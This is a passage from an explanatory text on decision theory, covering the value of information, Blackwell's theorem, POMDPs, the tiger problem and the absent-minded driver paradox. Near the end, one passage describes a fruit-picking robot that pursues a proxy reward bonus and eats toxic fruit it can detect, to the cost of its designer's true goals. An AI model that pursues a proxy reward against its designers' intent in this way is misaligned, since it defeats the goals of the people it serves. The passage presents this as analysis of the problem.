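D(o) = ½ × (the average of |d(w)| − |the average of d(w)|),

where the averages use the probabilities P(w | o). For a red fruit, d is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The average of |d| is 12 and the average of d is +4, so D is ½ × (12 − 4) = 4. For a green fruit the averages are 18 and −14, so D is ½ × (18 − 14) = 2. Both agree with the direct calculation.

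With two actions, the formula simplifies to the smaller of two totals. The first is what eating gains over leaving, weighted by probability and summed over the worlds where eating is better. The second is what leaving gains over eating, weighted and summed in the same way over the worlds where leaving is better. For a red fruit the totals are 8 and 4, so the regret is 4. There is some regret whenever each action is strictly better with positive probability.

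If a fruit is ripe with probability q, the regret is the smaller of 10q and 20(1 − q). The regret is highest, at about 6.7, when q is two thirds. At that probability, the forager is indifferent between eating and leaving, and would gain most from knowing whether the fruit is ripe.

### How often ambiguity leads to conflict

Meng and colleagues also ran a simulation to see how often ambiguity matters. An object has a hidden orientation in three dimensions, but the agent sees only positions in a plane. An orientation and its mirror image on the other side of the plane produce the same positions, so two equally likely orientations remain. The agent then chooses between two movement programs, trying to minimize the squared distance between the object's final position and a goal. It knows the dynamics exactly and computes the best choice without learning, so any loss comes from missing information.

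The test covered 1,536 histories of observations and 25 goals, or 38,400 pairs, and was repeated under shifted conditions. By design, half the histories were ambiguous. In the other half, an extra rotation revealed the orientation, and the irreducible regret was zero.

| | Original conditions | Shifted conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous pairs in which the best actions conflicted | 26.98% | 30.27% |
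| Average irreducible regret, all pairs | 0.332 | 0.398 |
| Average irreducible regret, conflicting pairs only | 2.46 | 2.63 |
| Average cost with full information | 324.9 | 394.6 |

So in about seven out of ten ambiguous cases, the same action was best for both orientations and the ambiguity did no harm. The overall loss was also small. Under the original conditions, an agent with full information had an average cost of about 325, and not knowing the orientation raised it by only about 0.1 percent. These figures depend on the two programs and the 25 goals, so we can't infer from them how often ambiguity matters elsewhere. A robot choosing between a safe path and a cliff could have fewer conflicts but much larger losses.

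In another demonstration, the researchers used a physics simulator to build two scenes with identical camera images. The objects move at different velocities, and the best actions are opposite. Better image processing would not help an agent that sees only that image.

### Why refinement never lowers the best value

An agent with a refinement of a coarse perception map can match the best policy for the coarse map, and it may have better policies as well. It can copy any coarse policy by giving each fine cell the action that the policy gives to the coarse cell around it. In each world, it then takes the same action as under the coarse policy, so it gets the same expected utility. The same argument covers lotteries.

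The theorem concerns the best *available* policy, so an agent that chooses badly can still do worse after a refinement. The cautious forager with two priors did worse when it saw colour, as did Geanakoplos's gambler when it looked at the dial.

Conversely, if map A doesn't refine map B, an agent does better with B in some decision problem. Then A puts some worlds v and w in the same cell, while B separates them. Suppose the agent wins a prize of 1 for correctly naming which of v and w is actual, and all payoffs are zero in other worlds. An agent with map B wins in both v and w, while an agent with map A has to give the same answer in both. B therefore does better as long as v and w both have positive prior probability. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, also treat refinement as the test of which partition is more informative.

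The *value of information* is the difference between the best attainable values with and without it. For two actions, Meng and colleagues give an exact formula for what an agent loses when cells merge. Eating beats leaving by 4 for red fruit, and leaving beats eating by 14 for green fruit. Each colour has probability 0.5, so the weighted totals are 2 in favour of eating and 7 in favour of leaving. The loss from merging the cells is the smaller total, 2, which is the value of colour vision. If the same action were best for both colours, the forager would lose nothing by being unable to tell them apart.

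The table below shows how much several kinds of perception are worth to the forager. The third column gives Shannon's measure of information in bits. For a noiseless map, this is the sum of P(o) × log₂(1 / P(o)) over all percepts o.

| What the forager perceives | Best policy | Information | Best value | Irreducible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | leave everything | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| vinegar smell of toxic red fruit | leave everything | 0.47 bits | 0 | 5 |
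| colour | eat red | 1 bit | 2 | 3 |
| colour and vinegar smell | eat red with no smell | 1.36 bits | 4 | 1 |
| toxicity of every fruit | eat ripe | 1 bit | 5 | 0 |

The vinegar smell by itself adds nothing to expected utility, because a fruit without it is still too likely to be green and toxic. For a forager that already sees colour, the smell adds 2. The value of a sense therefore depends on the agent's other senses, so we can't simply add up separate values. The value also depends on the available actions. A blindfolded forager that can nibble gets an expected utility of 2 by nibbling everything, so seeing colour adds only 0.2.

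### More bits, lower accuracy

Smelling toxicity provides fewer bits than seeing colour and smelling vinegar combined, but it is worth more. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) examines this pattern by listing every case in a very small world. The paper grew out of a debate over whether evolution favours true perception. It is also an unreviewed preprint, but its main results are simple enough to check by hand.

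The world has four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11. The agent has three tasks, each a yes-or-no question: whether the left digit is 1, whether the right digit is 1, and whether the two digits differ. Its score is the proportion of correct answers. There are fifteen ways to sort the four states into categories.

For the left-digit task, the categories {00, 01} and {10, 11} provide 1 bit and allow a perfect score. The categories {00, 10}, {01} and {11} provide more information, an average of 1.5 bits, because half the time they identify the state exactly (2 bits) and half the time they leave two possibilities (1 bit). But 00 and 10 have different left digits and must get the same answer, so the best possible score is 75 percent.

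Neither of these groupings refines the other. When one grouping does refine another, the theorem guarantees that the finer one can't do worse. The enumeration contains 45 pairs in which one grouping strictly refines the other, which gives 135 comparisons over the three tasks. The finer grouping had the higher best score in 90 comparisons and tied in the other 45. The split between higher scores and ties depends on this world and these tasks.

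Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues also compared all 105 pairs of groupings on the three tasks and on every equal mixture of them. The grouping with more information had the higher best score in 296 of these 735 comparisons and the lower one in 60. In the rest, the amounts of information or the best scores were equal. More information usually helped when there was no tie, but measuring the amount of information can't replace checking which states an agent confuses.

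All these scores are for an agent that chooses its answers to suit the task. An agent that distinguishes all four states has the information it needs for every task, but if it keeps giving the answers that were right for one task, only half of them will be right on each of the other two.

### Noisy percepts and Blackwell's theorem

At dusk every fruit can look red or green, so we can't compare perception maps by their cells. The corresponding idea for noisy senses is *garbling*. Map B is a garbling of map A if we can produce B's percepts by passing A's percepts through a further random step that doesn't depend on the world:

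P_B(o′ | w) = the sum, over all percepts o, of P_A(o | w) × G(o′ | o),

where G(o′ | o) is the probability that the extra step turns o into o′. Dusk is a garbling of daylight, because we can reproduce it by taking the colour seen in daylight and switching it one time in ten.

A garbling never improves the best attainable value. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) explain in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* that an agent with map A can run the random step itself and then follow any policy it would have used with map B. A forager in daylight could simulate dusk by switching colours at random, and would then do exactly as well as a forager at dusk. It has no reason to do this, since its best value is 2 in daylight and only 1.1 at dusk.

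The statistician David Blackwell proved the much harder converse in the early 1950s. If map A's best value is at least as high as map B's for every prior, set of actions and utility function, then B is a garbling of A. By *Blackwell's theorem*, which combines the two directions, A is at least as good as B in every decision problem if and only if B is a garbling of A.

The converse has a geometrical proof. Suppose B is not a garbling of A, and let each available action be to name one of B's percepts. Any policy for an agent with map A produces a table of probabilities, one for each action in each world. If we allow lotteries, these tables form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also in the set. B's table is outside the set, since otherwise B would be a garbling of A. We can therefore find a weight for each entry that gives B's table a higher weighted total than any table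 in the set. We then divide each weight by the prior probability of its world and use the results as utilities. In this decision problem, an agent with map B that names its percept has a higher expected utility than any agent with map A.

We only need to compare A and B under one prior that gives every world a positive probability. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2014) shows that changing the prior from P to Q has the same effect as multiplying every utility in world w by Q(w) / P(w). So if A does at least as well as B for every utility function under that one prior, it does so under all priors.

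*Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) describes the theorem as linking an experiment's value in use to the process that produces its signals, and works out which other rankings of experiments link the two in the same way.

### Why many perception maps have no ranking

Many pairs of maps fail Blackwell's condition in both directions. Suppose the forager can choose between two tests for toxicity. The strict test gives an alarm for every toxic fruit and for one ripe fruit in ten. The lenient test never gives a false alarm but misses one toxic fruit in ten. With either test, the forager should eat exactly when there is no alarm.

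| Test | Value if eating toxic fruit costs 20 | Value if it costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| strict | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| lenient | 4 | 4.75 |

The strict test is better when toxic fruit is dangerous, and the lenient test is better when toxic fruit only causes a mild stomach ache. So neither test can be a garbling of the other, even though they provide the same number of bits, since half of all fruits are toxic. Rauh and colleagues use the same two patterns of noise in one of their examples.

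Rauh and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that two maps can't in general be ranked by bits, even if one provides at least as many as the other under every possible prior. Their own example shows how comparing bits under a single prior can mislead. It has three worlds and two sensors that each read 0 or 1.

| World | Prior | Chance that sensor X reads 1 | Chance that sensor Y reads 1 | Action that pays 1 |
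|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/8 | 1/3 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 3/8 | 1/3 | 2/3 | action 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | action 1 |

Sensor X responds to worlds 0 and 1 in the same way. It behaves like sensor Y would if something first replaced world 0 or 1 with a random choice between them. Under the prior in the table, this blurring reduces the Shannon information from about 0.66 bits for Y to about 0.31 for X. But an agent's expected utility is 1/2 with X and only 3/8 with Y. Sensor Y is good at recognising world 0, where the choice of action makes no difference, but it often confuses worlds 1 and 2, which need opposite actions.

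This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, because the blurring happens before the sensor responds. A garbling adds noise *after* the percept, which an agent can always imitate, but the agent would have to change the world to imitate noise that enters before its sensor.

Noisy maps also lack a convenient property of partitions. Two partitions always have a coarsest common refinement, which makes every distinction that either of them makes and no others. Bertschinger and Rauh prove that noisy maps have a counterpart when there are only two worlds, but not in general when there are three or more. An engineer who wants to replace two sensors with one may then find many that are at least as good as both in every decision problem, but no least informative one among them.

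Theorists can rank more pairs of experiments if they require less than Blackwell's ordering does. Bertschinger and Rauh discuss an ordering that considers only problems with two actions. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) instead relaxes the conditions on the extra step G, and its weaker ordering ranks some pairs that Blackwell's can't. Under that ordering, no experiment ranks above one that lets an observer work out exactly how common each state is. The ordering may suit a researcher with a lot of data better than a forager who has to decide about a single fruit.

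### When more information can still hurt

The refinement theorem assumes that getting information doesn't reduce the agent's utility and changes nothing else. If looking at a fruit's colour reduced the forager's utility by more than 2 units, it would do better to leave every fruit without looking.

Information can also hurt an agent when others change their actions because the agent has it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* gives the example of two firms that make the same product. Suppose they have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If the second firm instead sees the first firm's output before choosing its own, the first firm makes 6 units, knowing that the second will respond by making only 3. The price falls to 3, and the second firm earns 9 instead of 16.

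The second firm would like to ignore what it sees and make 4 units anyway, so that the first firm would have no reason to make 6. But once the first firm has made 6, the second earns only 8 by making 4, so its threat to ignore the information is not credible. Using the information is still the second firm's best response at that point, but it is harmed because the first firm knows in advance that it will do so.

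*'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and Zamir, 1997) shows with examples that information in games can help everyone, help only the player who gets it, help only a player who doesn't, or hurt both. *Value of information in noncooperative games* proves that almost every game allows some small change that gives a player less information and a higher expected utility, unless the theorist restricts which changes to consider.

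In a *zero-sum* game, however, where one player's gain is the other's loss, Lehrer and Rosenberg note that a player's equilibrium payoff can't fall when that player gets more information. The player can ignore the information and still guarantee the old payoff. They also prove that Blackwell's ranking holds for repeated zero-sum games in which only one player receives information about the state. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) describes another class of games, in which more information benefits every player. These games have a single combination of payoffs that is best for everyone, such as a game between two foragers who share all their food equally and agree on what they want to eat.

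## Acting over time with limited memory

A toxic fruit causes illness an hour later, which is too late to help a forager that makes only one choice. Suppose instead that the forager finds a tree of green fruit, and that each tree's fruit is either all ripe or all toxic. Nibbling a green fruit has an expected utility of −0.4, so a forager that could reach only one would leave it. If it can reach two, it can nibble the first, wait an hour, and eat the second only if it still feels well. This plan has an expected utility of −0.4 + 0.2 × 10 = +1.6. It requires memory, because feeling well is evidence that the tree's fruit is ripe only if the forager remembers nibbling the first one.

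### States, rewards and histories

When an agent acts repeatedly, its surroundings may change between one choice and the next, partly because of what it does. The standard model for this is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six parts:

- S, a set of states, where a state is what the world is like at one moment
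- A, the action set
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that the state becomes s′ if the agent takes action a in state s
- R(s, a), the reward, which is the immediate utility that the agent can expect from taking a in s
- Ω, the set of percepts
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of percept o when action a has led to state s′

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. The present state must therefore include anything from the past that still matters. For example, if a fruit makes the forager ill after an hour, the state has to include what is in the forager's stomach.

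The agent tries to maximise its expected total reward. If the process has no fixed end, the total could be infinite, so modellers usually multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that this gives the same expected total as a process that stops with probability 1 − γ after each step.

A world must now include the starting state and how the surroundings would respond to every possible sequence of actions. The agent can use its *history*, the sequence of everything it has perceived and done, rather than just a single percept. A policy assigns an action or a lottery to each history.

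### Why a belief state is enough

Histories grow with every step, but an agent that knows the model doesn't need to store them. It can keep a *belief state* b, which gives the probability b(s) of each current state s. After it takes action a and receives percept o, the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × (the sum, over all states s, of T(s, a, s′) × b(s)) / P(o | a, b).

The sum works out how likely s′ was after the action, before the percept arrived. The rest is Bayes' rule.

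Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four squares in a row. The third square is the goal, and the other three look alike. The agent can try to go east or west. It moves in the intended direction nine times in ten and in the opposite direction otherwise, but stays put if a wall blocks it. At the start, it is equally likely to be on any of the three non-goal squares.

| What has happened | Square 1 | Square 2 | Goal | Square 4 |
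|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| went east, no goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| went east again, no goal | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

Although all the percepts were the same, the agent now knows it is probably at the east end. If it had started on square 1 or 2, it would probably have reached the goal by now.

To see why the belief state is enough, suppose two different histories lead to the same one. For any action a, the expected reward is the sum of b(s) × R(s, a) over all states s, which is the same after both histories. The next percept depends only on the current state and the action, so each percept has the same probability after either history and leads to the same updated belief state. The same argument then applies to every later step. Each plan therefore has the same expected total reward after either history, so the agent loses nothing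 by forgetting which one occurred.

This argument depends on the agent having the right model. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the agent seems to get a reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that a correct model makes the agent's beliefs match the real probabilities. This match isn't guaranteed if the agent has the wrong T or O.

### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues also describe an agent facing two closed doors, with a tiger equally likely to be behind either one. The agent receives a reward of +10 for opening the safe door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and a report of the tiger's location that is correct with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door and the problem starts again.

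| Reports so far | Probability that they are right | Expected utility of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | −45 |
| one | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| two that agree | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| three that agree | 0.995 | +9.4 |

After two reports that agree, the odds that they are right are 0.85 × 0.85 to 0.15 × 0.15, or about 32 to 1. Two reports that disagree cancel out and return the agent to even odds.

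Listening lowers the agent's reward by 1 each time and doesn't affect what is behind the doors. It is useful only because it helps the agent distinguish two states that otherwise look the same. If the agent listens until one side is two reports ahead, it needs about 2.7 reports on average. Opening a door then has an expected reward of about 6.7, or about 4.0 after subtracting 2.7 for listening, compared with −45 for a blind guess.

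The first report has no value by itself, because opening a door after one report still has an expected utility of −6.5. An agent that listened only when the next report might lead it to open a door immediately would never start. An agent has to plan at least two reports ahead, just as the forager that nibbles a green fruit has to think about the second fruit.

How long the agent should listen depends on what happens after it opens a door. When the problem repeats forever and the agent discounts future rewards, Kaelbling and colleagues find that it should wait until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. Waiting longer would make each opening safer but delay the next one. If the agent opened a door only once and did not discount, it should wait for a lead of three, which is worth about +5.2, compared with +4.0 for a lead of two.

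With exactly two steps left and no discounting, the agent has no reason to open a door on the first step. If it did, the tiger would move, and the agent's best choice on the second step would be to listen. Listening first carries the same penalty and lets the agent use what it hears to choose a door.

The agent can follow the lead-of-two rule without calculating probabilities. It only needs to track which side is ahead and by how much, so the belief state, though always enough, is sometimes more than the agent needs. If the reports are right only 65 percent of the time, the best policy waits for a lead of five, so the agent has to count further. Kaelbling and colleagues say there is no known way to tell from the size of a problem how much memory its best policy will need.

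### Acting without memory

Suppose the agent in the row of four squares has no memory and its steps are now perfectly reliable. The three ordinary squares look the same, so a policy without a lottery must choose the same action in all three. If that action is "east", an agent that starts on square 4 pushes against the wall forever. If it is "west", an agent that starts on square 1 or 2 never reaches the goal.

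An agent that chooses each step by tossing a coin will eventually reach the goal from any square. This takes four steps on average with a fair coin, and about 2.9 with a coin that comes up "east" 72 percent of the time. An agent with memory can go east twice and then west if necessary, which takes two steps on average. Randomness helps less than memory, but it lets the agent sometimes act differently in places that look the same. Kaelbling and colleagues note that memoryless policies without randomness tend to get trapped in loops.

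Lotteries didn't help the forager deciding about a single fruit, but they help here because the agent can have the same percept several times on one journey.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, study a simple case with two junctions. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway. Exiting at the first junction leads to a disastrous area (utility 0), exiting at the second leads home (utility 4), and passing both means spending the night in a motel (utility 1). The junctions look identical, and at either one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

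If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1, so the best fixed action is to continue. But he can also toss a coin at each junction and continue with probability p. He then gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected utility is

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero when p = 2/3. The best policy is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, which has an expected utility of 4/3. Deciding by a fair coin would give him 5/4. A driver with a memory would continue once and then exit, for a utility of 4.

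The driver has to toss the coin separately at each junction. If he tossed it once in the bar and did the same thing at both junctions, he would never get home and would average at most 1.

Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the driver has no memory aids, such as moving a coin from one pocket to the other when he passes a junction, because they want to know what an agent should do when it can't tell which junction it has reached. They add that forgetting need not be the cause. A driver might remember every junction perfectly and still be unable to work out that this one is the seventeenth.

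### Two moments in one world

The forager's cell for "red" contains two worlds, only one of which can be actual. The driver knows exactly what the road is like, but he can't distinguish between two moments within one world, and both may occur on the same night.

The proof that an agent can choose cell by cell no longer works here because it assumed that each world involves a single choice. The driver may have to choose twice, and he gets home only if the same policy produces "continue" and then "exit". The chance of this is p(1 − p), which is zero for either fixed action and positive for every lottery between them.

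Piccione and Rubinstein call a decision problem *absent-minded* if the agent can pass through two indistinguishable moments in a single run. They prove that without absent-mindedness no lottery does better than the best fixed policy, a result they credit to J. R. Isbell (1957). In problems without absent-mindedness, expected utility is linear in the probabilities at each cell, so the agent can replace any lottery with its best action without loss, one cell at a time. In any absent-minded problem, some utilities make a lottery strictly better. For example, if a run in which the agent acts differently at two indistinguishable moments has utility 1 and every other run has utility 0, every fixed policy gets 0.

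The proof also assumed that the policy couldn't change the probability of any percept. The driver meets 1 + p junctions on average, so his policy affects how often he is in the cell. Piccione and Rubinstein put this in terms of Savage's theory, in which a state of the world doesn't depend on the agent's act. Whether the driver is at the second junction depends on his act, because he gets there only if he continues at the first.

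In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) find two related differences between agents with and without memory limits. If every policy is available, a policy that is best now is still best at the next step, after the agent has updated on what happened, but they give an example where limited memory makes this fail. They also prove that if every policy is available, only a policy without lotteries can be *uniquely* best, and they use an example based on the absent-minded driver to show that a lottery can be uniquely best among memoryless policies.

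### The plan and the calculation at the junction

Suppose first that the driver has no coin. In the bar he decides to continue at every junction, which gives a utility of 1. When he comes to a junction, he thinks that he is equally likely to be at either one, since his plan takes him past both. Exiting now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, so he wants to change his plan. Yet he has learned nothing new, because he knew he would come to a junction, and his preferences have not changed. If he concludes that he would exit at any junction, he must be at the first one, where exiting gives a utility of 0. He should then continue, and the same reasoning starts again.

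A coin doesn't remove the conflict. Under the plan to continue with probability 2/3, the driver meets the first junction every night and the second on two nights out of three. If he weights the junctions by how often he meets them, the probability that he is at the first is 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 0.6. Suppose he now considers a new probability p of continuing, which he will use here and at any later junction. If he is at the first junction, this is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. The expected utility is

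0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p).

This is highest when p = 1/3. By this calculation, keeping the plan is worth 1.6 and changing to p = 1/3 is worth 1.8. But a driver who continued with probability 1/3 at every junction would average 1, while the original plan averages 4/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict between two principles. One is that an agent shouldn't abandon its best plan unless its information or preferences change. The other is that an agent should always maximise expected utility given its present beliefs.

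### Aumann, Hart and Perry's reply

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the considerations in the bar and at the junction differ, but deny that there is a paradox. They argue that the driver can decide only what to do at his current junction. He should treat his behaviour at the other junction as fixed, while recognising that the same reasoning is right at both.

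Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other junction. Exiting now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues at the first junction, his expected payoff is (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 1 = 2. If he continues at the second, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore also worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Since the two actions are equally good, he has no reason to depart from his plan.

This is not a coincidence. Let x be the probability of continuing at the present junction and p the probability at the other. The driver is at the first junction with probability 1 / (1 + p) and at the second with probability p / (1 + p), so his expected utility is

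(x(4 − 3p) + p(4 − 3x)) / (1 + p).

Its slope in x is (4 − 6p) / (1 + p), which is zero exactly when p = 2/3, as in the bar. The calculation that gave p = 1/3 was wrong because it counted the second junction twice. It included the effect of the new policy there as a consequence of choosing at the first junction, and again for the case in which the driver is already at the second.

The plan is worth 4/3 in the bar but seems to be worth 1.6 at a junction, although the driver has learned nothing new. Aumann and colleagues explain such shifts in a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997). A passenger sits in a car that exits with probability 1/2 at each of two identical junctions it reaches. The probability that it passes both is 1/4 at the start, but 1/3 by the passenger's calculation at a junction. A ticket costs $30 and pays $100 if the car passes both. Buying one at the start loses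 $5 on average, but buying one at every junction gains $5 on average, because the passenger holds two tickets whenever the car passes both. Each probability is right for its own bet, because a passenger who bets at every junction makes more bets on some journeys than on others.

### What remains disputed

Most participants agree on what the driver should do. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves say that keeping to the best plan is "obviously the normative rule of behavior." The participants disagree about what justifies keeping to the plan at the junction, and in particular about what the driver controls there.

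In a reply to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein ask why a driver who changes his mind now shouldn't take that as evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances later. They also imagine a computer program that chooses his lottery at each junction and then lets him replace it, for the rest of the drive, with a fixed probability of continuing, so that his choice now also controls the later junction. Suppose the program uses the best plan and the replacement would continue with probability 1/3. If he assumes that he refused any earlier offer, accepting has the higher expected utility at the junction, but a driver who accepts averages 1 instead of 4/3. Continuing with probability 4/9 is the only policy for which no replacement has higher expected utility at the junction, and it averages about 1.19. Aumann and colleagues' reply depends on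 the driver not having this kind of control, so it doesn't settle what he should do if he has it.

The question of control also arises for agents that forget but are not absent-minded. Suppose a forager sees a fruit's colour in the morning and can keep the fruit or swap it for a berry worth +3. By evening it has forgotten the colour, and it must eat the fruit or make arrow poison from it. Eating is worth +4 for a red fruit, and poison is worth +6.2 from a green fruit but −2.2 from a red one. The best plan is to swap red fruit, keep green fruit and make poison in the evening, which averages 4.6 if the two colours are equally likely. But when the forager sees a red fruit, it would rather keep it and eat it, for +4 instead of +3, which works only if it can remember in the evening that it changed the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein compare this to an officer who can't describe the enemy's position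 to the artillery but may still be able to order it to fire. The standard model doesn't specify whether an agent that forgets its information can remember its conclusions.

Assuming that the driver controls only his present action may not be enough to find the best plan. Suppose the utilities are changed to 2 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 3 for passing both. Always continuing is best, with a utility of 3. But a driver who expects to exit at every junction has no reason to change, because he must be at the first junction, and continuing there would lead to the second exit. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai counts this as a weakness of Aumann and colleagues' approach, and adds that in the original problem without a coin, no action passes their test. Aumann and colleagues' answer to the coordination problem is that the driver can coordinate with himself only at the planning stage.

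Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, attributes the paradox to the model instead. He argues that no cell should contain two decisions on the same path, and replaces the driver with two agents who are equally likely to reach the first junction. If both use the same lottery, they settle on the original plan. Piccione and Rubinstein object that this game also has a solution in which one agent always exits and the other always continues, which gives an average payoff of 2 that the actual driver can't achieve.

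Others question the probability of 0.6. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, connects it to the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they make her forget the first waking. When she wakes, "thirders" give heads a probability of 1/3 and "halfers" give it 1/2. Schwarz argues that only thirders face the driver's paradox. A halfer divides the probability of each possible journey among the junctions on it, so the probabilities of the journeys don't change. A halfer driver therefore gives the first junction a probability of 2/3, and his plan is still worth 4/3.

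One problem with the halfer's position is that the driver must believe that, if he is at the first junction, he will exit there with probability 1/2, even though his coin tells him to exit only one time in three. Piccione and Rubinstein keep the coin's exit probability at one in three and find that the paradox remains with the halfer's probabilities. They also show that a halfer can lose money. Suppose a fair coin decides whether someone passes one junction or two, and at each junction they can take a bet that pays $1.10 if there is only one and loses $1 if there are two. A halfer accepts every time and loses 45 cents per journey on average, because they lose the bet twice when there are two junctions.

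Wei Dai asks why the driver needs a probability of being at the first junction to act. The driver could remember the plan, or work it out again, and follow it. *Updateless decision theory* generalises this approach: an agent should carry out the policy that looked best before it received any percepts. The wiki entry *Absent-minded driver dilemma* groups the case with problems in which a predictor or a copy links two decisions, and notes that here the agent's poor memory is enough to link them. The approach gives the right answer for the driver and always finds the best plan when one exists. But it leaves open what he should believe about where he is, which Wei Dai concedes is unsatisfying.

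## What the expected-utility figure represents

A ripe red fruit gives the forager +10 and a toxic one gives −20. Eating a red fruit has an expected utility of +4, which is not the payoff in any world of the cell. What this figure represents depends on what is being evaluated and on where the probabilities and utilities come from.

### An action, a policy and a perception map

The +4 belongs to an action given a percept, and the +2 belongs to the policy "eat if red". A perception map p also has a value, which is the value of the best policy it allows:

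V(p) is the highest expected utility, EU(π), of any policy π based on p. It equals the sum, over all percepts o, of the probability P(o) times the highest expected utility, EU(a | o), of any action a given o.

For the forager that sees colour, V(p) is also +2, because its best policy, "eat if red", has that expected utility. If the forager eats everything instead, its policy has an expected utility of −5, but the value of its perception map, V(p), is still +2.

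The forager expects +2 before it looks at a fruit, +4 if it then sees that the fruit is red, and 0 if it sees that the fruit is green. Looking doesn't change the fruit, and the two later figures still average +2. Someone deciding whether to give the forager better eyes should compare the values of perception maps, while a forager choosing what to do with a particular fruit needs the values of actions.

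All these figures leave out how much the results vary. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from their average, is 12 for eating red fruit, 3.2 for nibbling it, and zero for a safe berry worth exactly +4. The berry and the red fruit have the same expected utility, although only the fruit can make the forager ill. Treating them as equal is reasonable if the utilities already reflect how the forager feels about risk. If the utilities only counted calories, a cautious forager could sensibly prefer the berry.

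### Frequencies and beliefs

Suppose 0.8 is the share of red fruits in the forest that are ripe. The average payoff from eating red fruit then approaches +4 as the forager eats more of it. After ten red fruits, the forager's total is still below zero about 12 percent of the time, because four toxic fruits outweigh six ripe ones. After a hundred, the chance of a total below zero is less than 0.1 percent.

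The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists long-run arguments as one of two main types of argument for maximising expected utility. They are convincing when an agent survives to face the same choice many times and its payoffs add up. But a forager that has already eaten nine fruits may gain little from a tenth, and one that dies from its first toxic fruit cannot make up the loss through later choices.

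If 0.8 is instead the forager's confidence that the fruit is ripe, +4 is the forager's own estimate, and it can be badly wrong. In a forest where only half of the red fruits are ripe, this forager calculates correctly from a mistaken belief, so it expects +4 per red fruit but gets −5 on average.

Eating beats leaving only if the probability that the fruit is ripe is above 2/3, and the forager's prior determines which fruits pass this test. In the original example, four in five ripe fruits are red, and so are one in five toxic fruits. Keep these proportions and let r be the share of all fruits that the forager believes to be ripe. After it sees red, the probability of ripe is

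0.8r / (0.8r + 0.2(1 − r)),

which is above 2/3 when r is above 1/3. For green fruit, r has to be above 8/9.

| Believed share of ripe fruit | EU of eating red | EU of eating green | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −5 | −18.2 | leave everything |
| 0.5 | +4 | −14 | eat red |
| 0.7 | +7.1 | −8.9 | eat red |
| 0.9 | +9.2 | +0.8 | eat everything |

These foragers have the same perceptual abilities and preferences, and each maximises expected utility under its own prior. We would have to count the ripe fruits in the forest to find out which of them will do well.

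### A designer's score and biological fitness

The probabilities and utilities can also belong to someone other than the agent. An engineer who builds a fruit-picking robot can decide how good each result is, estimate how common each kind of fruit will be, and use the expected utility of +2 to forecast the robot's performance. The robot doesn't need to believe or want anything, so even a thermostat can have an expected utility in this sense.

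If the robot maximises a reward that differs from what the engineer cares about, each policy has two expected scores, one for the reward and one for the engineer's utilities. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines rewards that mix people's ultimate goals with the means they use to reach them. Suppose the engineer knows that red fruit is usually ripe and adds a bonus of 25 for eating anything red. The robot can smell vinegar on toxic red fruit, but it eats the fruit because doing so earns −20 + 25 = +5. Its average reward is 14.5, compared with 14 if it avoided fruit that smells of vinegar. By the engineer's original utilities, it averages 2, when avoiding that fruit would average 4. This bonus is large, but the paper constructs a simple example in which a slight mixing of means and ends leads to very poor results by the true reward.

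A biologist could instead treat the utilities as effects on the forager's number of offspring, and the probabilities as frequencies in the places where its ancestors lived. The forager doesn't have to estimate anything under this interpretation either. Whether evolution produces foragers that maximise this figure is an empirical question.

### Savage's theorem

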